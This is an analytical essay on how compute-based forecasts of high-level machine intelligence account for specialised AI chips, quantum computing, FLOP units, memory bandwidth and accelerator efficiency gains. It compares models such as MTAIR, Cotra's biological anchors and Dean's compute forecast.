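# Specialised Hardware and Quantum Computing in Forecasts of High-Level Machine Intelligence

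## What compute forecasts calculate and what they leave out

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. Some forecasters try to predict its arrival by surveying experts, extrapolating the spread of automation, or comparing AI with earlier technologies. Other forecasts start from computing power. The forecaster estimates how much calculation it would take to create an HLMI and how much a well-funded project could buy in each future year, then finds the first year in which the project could buy enough. AI researchers call this calculation "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

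Most of these forecasts describe hardware by a single trend, the rising amount of computation that a dollar buys. A single trend cannot represent a chip that helps one approach to AI much more than another, or quantum computers, which could speed up some calculations greatly and most others not at all. How much these gaps matter depends on how the forecast uses the trend.

### The basic calculation

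The compute available to a project in a given year is its budget multiplied by price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Write B(t) for the budget in year t, P(t) for price-performance, and R for the compute that an HLMI requires. The forecast date is the first year in which

B(t) × P(t) ≥ R.

All three quantities are uncertain, R most of all, so careful forecasters give each a probability distribution and get a range of dates.

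The left-hand side has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, puts the growth in training compute (the compute that goes into setting a model's parameters) at 4.4 times a year since 2010, and attributes most of it to spending. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives roughly 5 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Another analysis by Epoch AI breaks the growth into parts: each year the chips' speed rose by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53. Multiplied together, these come to about 3.6, somewhat below the overall 4.2 in the same analysis, because some models lack data on one part or another. Taken in logarithms, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the product. (Chip speed isn't the same thing as price-performance, since a faster chip may also cost more.)

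How soon a project reaches a given amount of compute depends heavily on which of these trends continue. The largest training run in Epoch's summary, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose, for illustration, that HLMI requires a thousand times as much. If training compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, a project reaches that amount in just under five years. If training runs stop getting longer, but chips keep improving and projects keep buying more of them, it takes about eight years. If only chip speed keeps improving, it takes twenty.

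### Better algorithms and effective compute

Algorithms improve too, and a better algorithm does the same job with less compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, credits innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, with a massive reduction in the compute behind any given level of capability. Forecasters handle this with "effective compute": compute multiplied by a factor A(t) for better algorithms, so that different years can be compared. The condition becomes

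B(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ R,

with A equal to 1 in the starting year. Dividing R by A instead gives the same answer.

The growth rate of A is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on large language models, argues against the steeper estimates. It estimates that gains in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), are probably less than tenfold, or around 30% a year. Even this rate, added to the growth in chip speed in the example above, cuts the twenty years to about eleven.

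Hardware gains and software gains also reach a project differently. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the yearly change in effective compute E has three terms, which in simplified notation are

change in E = g × E − d × E + H × S × I.

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, d the rate at which hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, H and S the current hardware and software efficiency, and I the investment in new compute. A software improvement gets more out of every chip already installed. A hardware improvement enters only through the last term, because it applies only to new purchases. A specialised chip ten times as good as its predecessor therefore doesn't immediately give anyone ten times the compute.

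### The MTAIR model

Omissions in the model from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project prompt the rest of this inquiry. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) presented a preliminary version as a sequence of forum posts by several contributors, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is a summary report. The project maps the hypotheses and disagreements behind debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, using software that can take probability estimates. The date HLMI arrives is only one part of the map and serves as an input to the rest.

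"Modeling Transformative AI Risks" (MTAIR) defines HLMI as machines able, "individually or collectively", to perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or to learn them quickly by human standards. Definitions vary in ways that affect the hardware question. In a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser suggested a definition with a cost limit. It requires the machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations, after no more than six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The MTAIR definition has no such limit, and cost is instead accounted for through what a project can afford.

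The hardware module follows the basic calculation, dividing a project's potential budget by the cost of compute. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021 and follows the recent steep trend in spending for an uncertain number of years. After that it grows with world GDP, unless there is a race. If companies race, the budget rises to a share of world GDP similar to technology firms' research spending. A large government project gets about 1% of the richest country's GDP, based on Apollo and the Manhattan Project.

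On the cost side, the forecast assumes that computation per dollar keeps growing until the trend of packing more transistors onto flat silicon chips, loosely called Moore's law, runs out. Both the pace of this trend and its end date are treated as uncertain. A new growth rate, also uncertain, then takes over. Possible sources of this later growth include three-dimensional chips, optical computing, spintronics (which uses the spin of electrons), atomically precise manufacturing, hardware designed with the help of AI, and specialised hardware. Each year there is some chance that this growth stops. It may also stop at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, unless engineers get round that with reversible computing.

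The resulting estimate of the compute available in each year is an input to seven separate paths to HLMI. The compute requirements come from five "anchors", rough estimates of how much compute it would take to train an HLMI. Four are taken, with small changes, from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. The anchors are based on the computation in biological evolution, the computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood, a neural network sized by the human genome, a network sized by the brain, and an extrapolation of how current deep learning improves with compute.

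| Path | What it involves | Source of the compute requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Selection among many candidates over many generations | The evolution anchor, reduced because engineers could be more efficient than nature |
| Current deep learning plus ordinary advances | Large neural networks trained from a nearly blank start | A weighted mix of all five anchors, adjusted for better algorithms |
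| Hybrid statistical-symbolic AI | Statistical learning combined with hand-designed symbolic methods | The deep-learning requirement times an uncertain factor |
| Cognitive-science approach | Imitation of the mind's higher-level processes | The human-lifetime anchor |
| Whole brain emulation or brain simulation | A working model of a brain, built up from its lower-level parts | The brain's own computation as a minimum, more if the simulation needs it |
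| Neuromorphic AGI (artificial general intelligence) | The brain's low-level processes without a humanlike overall structure | The human-lifetime anchor |
| Other methods | Anything unforeseen | None; a yearly chance that a new method appears and succeeds |

A path generally succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready, and the earliest path to succeed sets the date. The paper notes that this rule creates two opposing biases. If the estimates for the paths have independent errors, the earliest estimate is likely to be too early. Within a path, the estimate for the last requirement to be met is likely to be too late. The paper corrects for neither bias because it is unclear which is larger.

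The forecast combines these paths with dates estimated from comparisons with other ambitious projects and from trends in automation, and weights each method. Compute matters to those estimates too, particularly if hardware is the main driver of better algorithms. Barnett found that among 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the compute requirements of those that took significant resources to develop doubled each year. This fits the idea that algorithmic research depends on hardware, though researchers may simply be using compute because they have it.

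### What its authors leave out

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR)* lists three omissions from its hardware module. The module leaves out the possibility that specialised hardware may have different effects on different paths to HLMI. It also leaves out how quantum computing might affect progress, and it doesn't allow different successors to today's silicon chips to have different growth rates in computation per dollar.

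The model includes specialised hardware among the things that might keep price-performance growing after Moore's law, and recognises that it could mean more effective compute for the algorithms of interest. But the model uses the same compute figure for every path. Suppose a new chip made brain simulation a hundred times cheaper and did nothing for deep learning. A user could either apply that gain to every path, which would be wrong for deep learning, or to none, which would be wrong for brain simulation.

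The omission about growth rates is less serious. The single growth rate assumed after Moore's law is uncertain, so a wide enough distribution can cover both fast and slow successors. But it can't represent a link between the successor and the path to high-level machine intelligence, such as optical computing growing quickly and mainly benefiting neural networks.

The paper also does not distinguish between types of chip, on the grounds that similar trends apply to all of them. A CPU, or central processing unit, is a general-purpose processor that can run almost any program but does relatively few calculations at once. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits computer graphics and neural networks. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a custom chip designed for one narrow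 class of computation, which makes it less flexible but faster or cheaper.

A quantum computer departs more radically from conventional hardware. It stores information in qubits, physical systems such as single ions or small superconducting circuits, which can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, and one operation can change all of them. But reading out the qubits gives only one outcome, at random, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes, so this doesn't amount to trying 2^n answers in parallel. An algorithm gains only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Researchers know how to do this for a limited set of problems, most famously factoring large numbers. Qubits are also far more error-prone than transistors, so a long calculation without error correction would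 almost certainly fail. Error correction spreads the information of one reliable "logical" qubit over many "physical" ones and repeatedly checks for errors without reading the information itself. In a standard version of the surface code, a widely studied scheme, a logical qubit on a grid d qubits wide takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. If the physical error rate is low enough, a wider grid makes the logical qubit more reliable, but the number of physical qubits grows quickly, reaching 1,249 per logical qubit at d = 25.

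### The case for leaving it out

MTAIR grants that the omitted effects may be important, but leaves them out because they are complex and difficult to model. Seven paths and half a dozen kinds of hardware make about forty combinations, and someone would have to supply a defensible number for each. Made-up numbers could easily make a forecast worse than leaving the effects out. But the difficulty of modelling these effects doesn't indicate whether they would shift the forecast by a few months or a few decades.

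In a comment under the MTAIR post on hardware and paths, a member of the team compared the simple treatment of Moore's law with the decision to lump CPUs, GPUs and ASICs together. The commenter was unsure how much either simplification mattered to anyone's view of when AGI will arrive, and asked to hear from anyone who expected AGI by 2035 if Moore's law continued but by 2050 if it ended before 2030. Someone replying conceded that few people would put it that way, but suggested that some do expect growth to fall to less than a fifth of its former pace once Moore's law ends. If hardware is the bottleneck, the timing of that slowdown could matter a great deal.

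The exchange did not resolve the question of chip types, and similar trends don't resolve it either. Two kinds of chip can improve at the same yearly rate while one stays twenty times better at a particular job. A forecast date depends on the level of price-performance as well as its growth, and switching to the better chip produces a jump in that level that neither trend shows.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies ten conditional probabilities to reach an estimate of 0.4%. It also claims that any such system built by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors, powered by electricity and made in capital-intensive factories. If that is right, a forecaster concerned with the next couple of decades loses little by ignoring more exotic successors to silicon. The claim gives no reason to leave out specialised chips, though, because ASICs are made of transistors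 in the same factories.

Muehlhauser's older argument is the most general: capabilities are easier to forecast over the long term than the technologies that deliver them, because economic and other incentives are tied more strongly to the capability. For example, it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which architecture will do the computing. Buyers want cheap computation and don't much care where it comes from, so if one kind of chip stops improving, money moves to another and the trend may continue. This is a good reason to trust a broad price-performance trend over any detailed prediction about future chips. But the argument assumes that a unit of computation is about equally useful whichever machine supplies it, which isn't true of specialised or quantum hardware.

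Muehlhauser put very little weight on hardware extrapolation, partly because he thought "operations per second" was too narrow a measure. Better algorithms, or better field-programmable gate arrays (chips that users can rewire after manufacture), could matter a great deal in practice while barely changing that measure, and he saw no clear way to extrapolate such advances. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly divide the credit for deep learning between software and the graphics chips that happened to suit it. Sara Hooker has since named this kind of luck the hardware lottery. His study mentions quantum computing only in a list of possible disruptions, which also includes an end to Moore's law and the collapse of society.

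## Checking how a forecast counts compute and treats hardware

The MTAIR team published a list of what its hardware module leaves out. Few forecasters do that, so anyone judging a forecast usually has to examine it piece by piece to find what it omits. Four steps are enough in most cases.

1. Find the hardware term, the quantity that turns dollars or chips into computation. It is usually FLOP per dollar or a growth rate for it. If the forecaster gives only total compute and total spending, divide one by the other.
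2. Write down the exact unit. "FLOP" alone isn't enough. Note how many bits each number takes, whether the speed is a chip's theoretical peak or what a program achieves, and whether the price is for renting, buying or owning and running the chip.
3. Decide how specialised chips get in. The trend may absorb them, because the forecaster fitted it to chips that were becoming more specialised all along. The forecaster may add them as a separate factor. Or they may be absent, as in a trend for general-purpose processors that nobody has corrected for AI work.
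4. Search the text for "quantum", then for vaguer words such as "paradigm" and "exotic". If a passage turns up, check whether any number depends on it. If the forecast date would be the same without the passage, the forecaster has mentioned quantum computing but hasn't modelled it.

The third step takes the most judgement. A price trend that starts with CPUs and ends with GPUs already includes a good deal of specialisation, even if the forecast doesn't mention it. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on forecasting compute, gives the example of Moore's law, which tracks the number of transistors and so doesn't capture the switch from CPUs to GPUs. AI hardware performance can therefore rise much faster than transistor counts. But a forecaster who fits a trend to AI chips and then adds an extra gain for using AI chips counts the same gain twice.

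### Cotra's factor of six

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", measures hardware progress in FLOP per dollar. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the report has this figure doubling every 2.5 years and levelling off by 2100 after a gain of six orders of magnitude. That is about half as many orders of magnitude as in the previous 60 years. Hardware would reach the ceiling in about 50 years if it kept doubling at that rate, but Cotra uses an S-shaped curve, so growth slows near the ceiling.

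An appendix to the report gives reasons to expect gains on this scale. Over roughly 20 years, FLOP per dollar might rise 144-fold:

3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144.

The factor of 3 is for more efficient transistors, and the factor of 6 is for designing chips around deep learning. The factors of 2 mostly concern cost. As chips improve more slowly, each design stays in use for longer, so manufacturers can spread research costs over more sales (the first factor of 2) and buyers can spread the purchase price over more years (the second). The last factor of 2 combines economies of scale, closer optimisation and a little further specialisation.

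The gains in the itemised list multiply to about 144-fold over 20 years, or one doubling every 2.8 years. That is slightly slower than doubling every 2.5 years, which would give a 256-fold gain. Without the factor of 6, the gain is 24-fold, or one doubling every 4.4 years.

That slower figure is close to what superforecasters expected in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters' median answers implied that the price of computation halves every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. Hadshar attributes the short-run difference from Cotra's inputs to efficiency gains specific to machine learning. Cotra counted these gains, but the tournament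 asked only about the retail price of computation on a widely used processor.

The match between 4.4 and 4.1 years is partly luck, because Hadshar attributes most of the long-run gap to different views about new technologies such as optical computing. Still, over 20 years one rate gives a 256-fold gain and the other about 29-fold. A reader who took both as forecasts of "the price of compute" would miss that they measure different things.

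The factor of 6 comes from multiplying two possible savings. Cotra estimated that communication (moving data around) made up 70–80% of the cost of a GPU, and that more local memory could cut total costs by a factor of about 3. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could cut them by another factor of 2. The factor of 3 looks generous, because reducing communication to the same cost as arithmetic would cut total costs by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5. Reaching 3 would require communication to cost less than arithmetic. Cotra called her hardware prices the estimates most likely to be "knowably mistaken" and wrote that she had interviewed no hardware experts about them.

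She expected the sixfold gain to happen once, within five to ten years of 2020. Much of that period has passed, and 8-bit arithmetic is now a standard feature of AI chips. Anyone who uses the sixfold gain in a forecast that starts today should first check how much of it current prices already include.

### Specialised chips in other forecasts

Some forecasts state the hardware term less directly. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, projects that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could train models with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. A reader can recover a hardware trend from two of the report's figures. The compute used for the largest models doubles about every seven months, while the cost of training them doubles about every ten. Cheaper computation has to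 supply the difference:

1/7 − 1/10 ≈ 1/23.

Compute per dollar doubles roughly every 23 months, or grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. This figure combines gains from better transistors and better chip design. Scharre adds that the projection needs no fundamental breakthrough in either, and that fundamentally new computing paradigms could bring more growth.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model of AI takeoff (how quickly AI goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability) simulates hardware research instead of assuming a fixed hardware trend. The simulation takes people and money as inputs and allows for diminishing returns and the time it takes to build chip factories. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In the median results, FLOP per dollar doubles every 3.1 years when full automation is ten years away and every 0.3 years when it is one year away. But this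 research raises only one quantity, physical compute. In Open Philanthropy's summary, AGI comes from scaling up approaches within current machine learning.

According to a 2025 comparison described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson both underestimated yearly growth in effective compute. Effective compute also depends on spending and software, so the underestimates may not be due to hardware effects missing from the forecasts.

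Two Epoch AI models each represent hardware with a single quantity. In *GATE*, the hardware-efficiency term H applies to every new purchase of compute. The *direct approach interactive model* has four adjustable parts: investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute needed. Investment and hardware price-performance together determine the "physical FLOP" available each year. In both models, a user who expects better AI chips can raise the hardware number but can't specify which computations benefit.

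*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, covers chips in the most detail. It starts from the number of chips rather than from dollars. It forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, with chip production contributing a factor of 1.65 and chip efficiency, meaning performance per unit of silicon area, contributing 1.35. For example, Nvidia's planned Rubin chip would be six times as fast as its H100 (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) but 2.4 times as large, making it 2.5 times as efficient after three years.

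Dean extrapolates an existing trend for AI chips, which already includes gains from past specialisation, and then adds a small gain for new specialisation. In the forecast, AI companies automate some chip design in 2027 and produce a wave of chips built for inference (running finished models). This raises the average chip's efficiency from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100, a gain of 9%.

| Forecast | Hardware term | Specialised chips | Quantum computing |
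|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | FLOP per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years up to a ceiling | Added: a one-time factor of 6 within the supporting list | Named as a distant possibility, with no number |
| Davidson, 2023 | FLOP per dollar, driven by simulated research | Absorbed in physical compute | No separate term |
| Scharre, 2024 | Implied FLOP per dollar, up about 1.4 times a year | Absorbed in the trend | New paradigms mentioned as a possible extra |
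| *GATE*, 2025 | Hardware efficiency, H | Absorbed in H | No separate term |
| Epoch AI, direct approach | Hardware price-performance | Absorbed in price-performance | No separate term |
| Dean, 2025 | Performance per chip area, up 1.35 times a year, and chip production | Absorbed in the trend, plus 9% in 2027 | Not mentioned |

All six compute forecasts include specialised chips in some form, and two put a number on future gains. None can represent a chip that helps one approach to AI more than another. This is reasonable for most of them, because they consider only one broad approach, scaling up neural networks. The omission matters much more in MTAIR, where any of seven paths could be the first to reach high-level machine intelligence.

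The six forecasts are also less independent than they seem. Two come from Epoch AI, which describes its direct approach model as closest to Cotra's. Scharre relies on Epoch AI's analysis, Dean extrapolates one of its trends, and Davidson's assumption about the compute needed for AGI is in line with Cotra's. The practice of using one hardware term may have spread from one model to the next.

### Where quantum computing would go

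The charge of omission is fairer for quantum computing, although Cotra does discuss it in a passage that Hadshar quotes. After listing the improvements she could foresee for silicon, she considered more exotic hardware, putting optical computing first and calling three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing "somewhat more distant". She would bet that FLOP per dollar eventually rises past the ceiling in her model, possibly by several orders of magnitude, but she left the ceiling unchanged.

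Participants in the forecasting tournament brought up quantum computing under two questions. Some said it could suddenly make computation cheaper, and one thought it was already accelerating progress. Others raised it when asked how much more efficiently researchers would train image classifiers, which is a question about algorithms.

In the condition B × P × A ≥ R, quantum computing belongs most naturally in R, the compute required, and only for paths whose main calculations have a suitable quantum algorithm. A quantum computer would reduce the number of steps only for certain problems, whereas a lower price per FLOP makes every calculation cheaper by the same factor.

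### What counts as a FLOP

A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Fewer bits mean less precision, but they also mean smaller circuits and less data to move, so a chip can do more operations per second. Neural networks work well at low precision. On chips that support both formats, moving from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the number of operations per second. Dean therefore describes one projected training run as either 2 × 10^28 FLOP at 16 bits or 4 × 10^28 at 8 bits. Confusing the two figures introduces a factor-of-two error, equivalent to two and a half years of falling prices at Cotra's rate.

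Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the US government uses in its export controls, adjusts for this. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100 does a little under 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is the same at 8 bits. The number of "H100-equivalents" in a stock of chips is its total TPP divided by 15,800.

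Measuring compute in TPP makes different chips easier to compare, but it cancels any gain from using fewer bits. Twice the operations at half the bits gives the same TPP, so Cotra's factor of 2 for 8-bit arithmetic disappears and her factor of 6 for specialised design shrinks to 3. If neural networks learn just as well with 8-bit numbers, TPP leaves out a real gain. A forecaster who applies Cotra's 6 to a stock of H100-equivalents is therefore mixing units.

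TPP also affects which chips a forecast includes. Dean counts a chip as relevant to AI only if it has a TPP of at least 4,000 and a TPP per square millimetre of silicon of at least 4. The rule excludes ordinary processors, but it could also exclude a chip with modest arithmetic performance and exceptionally fast memory.

No program reaches a chip's peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data, other chips and software. Well-run training jobs typically use 35–50% of peak, and poorly optimised ones 10–20%. Meta reported 38–43% for training the largest Llama 3.1 model. Raising this share from a third to a half has the same effect as making the chip 50% faster, but it does not appear in a trend based on peak speeds.

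Cotra's 2022 update shows how much can depend on these choices. Hadshar lists three corrections to the hardware estimate, only the first of which concerns a better chip. Nvidia's newer A100 delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the older chip Cotra had used. Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed. Chips achieved about half of their peak speed, up from about a third. Together, the corrections multiply to a factor between 6 and 13.5. Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 by a factor of 9.5, from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18.

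Prices also vary between buyers. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google spent about $22,000 on AI servers for each H100-equivalent it gained, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000. Dean attributes the difference to Google's in-house TPU chips. A forecast for "a well-funded project" may need to specify which company runs it.

### A chip with two speeds

Even a careful count of operations can badly overstate what a chip will do, because it leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and calculate with them.

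Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. Writing one token for one user means reading 70 gigabytes (GB). Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic comes to about 140 billion operations. Suppose the chip can move 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) and do 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Then

- moving the data allows 8,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 114 tokens a second;
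- the arithmetic allows 4.5 × 10^15 ÷ 1.4 × 10^11 ≈ 32,000 tokens a second.

The user gets 114 tokens, and the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. These chip figures are close to those of Nvidia's B200, which Dean lists at 8 TB/s and 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. That suggests about 5 × 10^15 at 8 bits, which would raise the arithmetic limit to about 36,000 tokens, but the user would still get 114.

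Serving many users together narrows the gap. The chip can read a parameter once and use it for every user's next token, so serving 10 users requires almost no more data movement than serving one. If parameters were all the chip had to read, throughput would grow in proportion to the number of users until about 280, where arithmetic would become the limit.

But the chip also has to read a separate key-value cache for each user. This cache stores intermediate results so that the chip doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token, and it grows with the length of the conversation. Dean gives the B200's memory as 192 GB. If each user's cache takes 1 GB, an illustrative figure, about 120 users fit beside the model.

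| Users served together | Total tokens per second, parameters only | Total tokens per second, with a 1 GB cache each | Tokens per second for each user, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 113 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,143 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 11,429 | 4,706 | 47 |

With 100 users, the chip produces about 40 times as many tokens as it does for one, and the gap between the two limits falls from 280-fold to about sevenfold. The gap can't close completely because the chip must read at least that user's 1 GB cache for each new token, which limits it to 8,000 tokens a second at 8 TB/s, however many users there are. Shorter conversations shrink the cache and let the chip get closer to its arithmetic limit.

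Dean works through the same trade-off on a larger scale, for 1,000 hypothetical inference chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each when set up to run as many copies as possible, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each when set up for speed. The first setup produces about 15 times as many tokens in total. Which is more useful depends on whether the work can be split among many copies or has to go step by step.

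For this part of the forecast, Dean therefore counts memory bandwidth instead of H100-equivalents, with one H100 set at 3.6 TB/s. The hypothetical chip is worth 100 H100s in processing performance but 200 in bandwidth, and existing designs can differ far more. Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, has 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth. At Dean's estimated prices, it provides roughly 90 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H100. But it holds only 44 GB, so the 70-billion-parameter model above wouldn't fit on one.

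Memory bandwidth limits training less often than it limits running a trained model, because training processes many pieces of text at once and reuses each parameter many times after reading it. FLOP is therefore a fair unit for forecasting when a project could afford to train an HLMI, but a poor one for estimating how many copies the project could then run, or how fast.

Even for training, FLOP may be getting less reliable as a measure. A growing share of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out attempts at tasks token by token, as in inference, and learns from the results. Dean assumes that chips achieve 35% of peak speed in pre-training but only 20% in this later stage, and expects the later stage to grow from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 95% in late 2027. On those assumptions, average speed falls from 29% of peak to about 21%, even if the chips stay the same.

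### One trend line or several

When almost all AI ran on GPUs and similar chips such as Google's TPUs, a single hardware trend worked reasonably well, because a chip with a higher peak speed was usually better at everything. Designs now vary more. Groq and Cerebras keep the model in SRAM, fast memory on the chip itself, whereas a GPU uses separate high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. D-Matrix builds its chips around memory to reduce data movement. Taalas hard-wires particular models into silicon. Some of these designs are well beyond the research stage, and Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

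The usual measures don't work well for these designs. Groq's processor has no HBM, so it adds nothing to a count of the HBM bandwidth that chipmakers have shipped, even though it moves data at 150 TB/s, nearly 19 times the B200's rate. FuriosaAI's chip is built around tensor contractions, a more general operation than the matrix multiplications in a GPU, and gets more calculation out of each piece of data it fetches. A multiplication does the same job on either chip, so critics who conclude that FuriosaAI's FLOP are different units of work seem to go too far. The chips differ in how much data they have to move, which again affects the bandwidth they need.

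Other gains don't appear in a chip's specifications. Nvidia's Rubin CPX system, announced in 2025, divides inference between two groups of GPUs, one for the phase with heavy arithmetic and the other for the phase with heavy memory traffic. This keeps more of the hardware busy without changing any chip's peak speed. A design that used less energy to move data would also raise the ceiling on compute that forecasters often calculate from the electricity supply and the efficiency of Nvidia's chips.

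Chip design is also getting faster. Adapting Nvidia's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. According to the company's chief scientist, an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. This is only one of many design steps, and the chip still has to be manufactured. But if designing a chip becomes much cheaper, specialised hardware could be profitable in smaller markets. This could matter a great deal for approaches such as brain simulation, which don't have deep learning's sales.

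One proposed remedy is to model each architecture separately instead of using a single trend. The forecaster would record the bottlenecks in each architecture itself, in its design and manufacture, and in its use in data centres. They would then follow the work on those bottlenecks and estimate how much performance would rise if one were removed. Cerebras depends partly on how many wafer-sized chips its manufacturer, TSMC, can produce. Groq is limited by the density and cost of SRAM, and by the number of chips needed to hold a large model. For GPUs, the largest losses come during use, from idle capacity and the different demands of training and inference.

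In mid-2026 this was still a plan without a published method. Its obvious drawback is that each architecture brings its own uncertain numbers, and the newest have almost no track record from which to estimate them. Muehlhauser's argument is another reason to doubt the plan. Buyers move to whatever is cheapest, so the overall trend may be steadier than the progress of any one design. The profiles would probably be most useful as a check on the overall trend, for instance by showing which bottleneck would have to be overcome for it to continue.

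Another proposal is instead to use a better common unit, measuring computation by how much uncertainty about the output each operation removes, in bits per second. Multiplying by a number already known to be zero would not count, because the result is known in advance. The same unit could apply to noisy analog chips and perhaps to quantum computers. But the measured amount of computation would depend on the data being processed, so a chip's specification sheet could give only an upper limit.

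These checks matter more the further ahead a forecast looks. Even according to the case for separate models, GPUs will probably stay dominant until 2028, so extrapolating from them may cause no large errors before then. Dean's forecast stops at the end of 2027, so it is fairly safe from such errors. Cotra's price curve runs to 2100, but she considered it solid only to about 2040.

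## Estimating the gains from chips built for AI

A new chip may outperform an old one because its design fits the job more closely or because it has more and better transistors. Forecasters need to estimate these gains separately. Better transistors help almost any program, so they belong in the general price trend, while a closer fit helps only the programs the designers had in mind, and much of that gain comes only once.

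Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the two by building a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model estimates how much faster a chip should be given its size, power limit, clock speed and manufacturing process. Whatever the model can't explain, they credit to specialisation, which includes better software:

gain from specialisation = total gain ÷ gain from better transistors.

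Bitcoin mining is a clean test of specialisation because every miner computes the same function. Between late 2012 and mid-2016, chips built only for mining became 510 times as fast per unit of chip area. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for specialisation. In a longer comparison, the best mining chip was about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as an ordinary CPU, but only 600 times as fast as the first dedicated chip. The move from CPUs to the first dedicated chip therefore brought about a 1,000-fold gain, and almost all the improvement after that came from better transistors. A forecaster who fits one exponential curve to data that include such a jump is in effect predicting more jumps of the same kind.

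### From CPUs to matrix units

The gains from AI hardware came in stages. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a set of slides by Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes most of them to reducing the energy a processor uses for things other than arithmetic. Adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but a fast CPU uses about 250 picojoules to carry out the add instruction, nearly all of it on fetching and scheduling.

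A GPU has much simpler machinery for handling instructions than a CPU, but it still spends about 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction and its data, compared with 1.5 picojoules on a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. Nvidia responded by making each instruction do more arithmetic. In 2017 it added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores. Dally's talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) gives the number of operations each instruction performs, which can be used to calculate the energy per operation.

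| GPU instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-and-adds together | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Small matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

The matrix instruction cuts the energy per operation by a factor of about 14, but only in programs whose work can be written as matrix multiplications.

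Google went further with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The first version had a large grid of 8-bit multiply-and-add units that passed data to their neighbours, so the chip could fetch each number once and use it many times. Google built it to avoid having to double its CPU data centres for speech recognition alone. Fuchs and Wentzlaff cite Google's result that TPUs were 80 times as energy-efficient as CPUs at running trained neural networks. The figure doesn't cover training, and the gain over a GPU with its own matrix units should be smaller.

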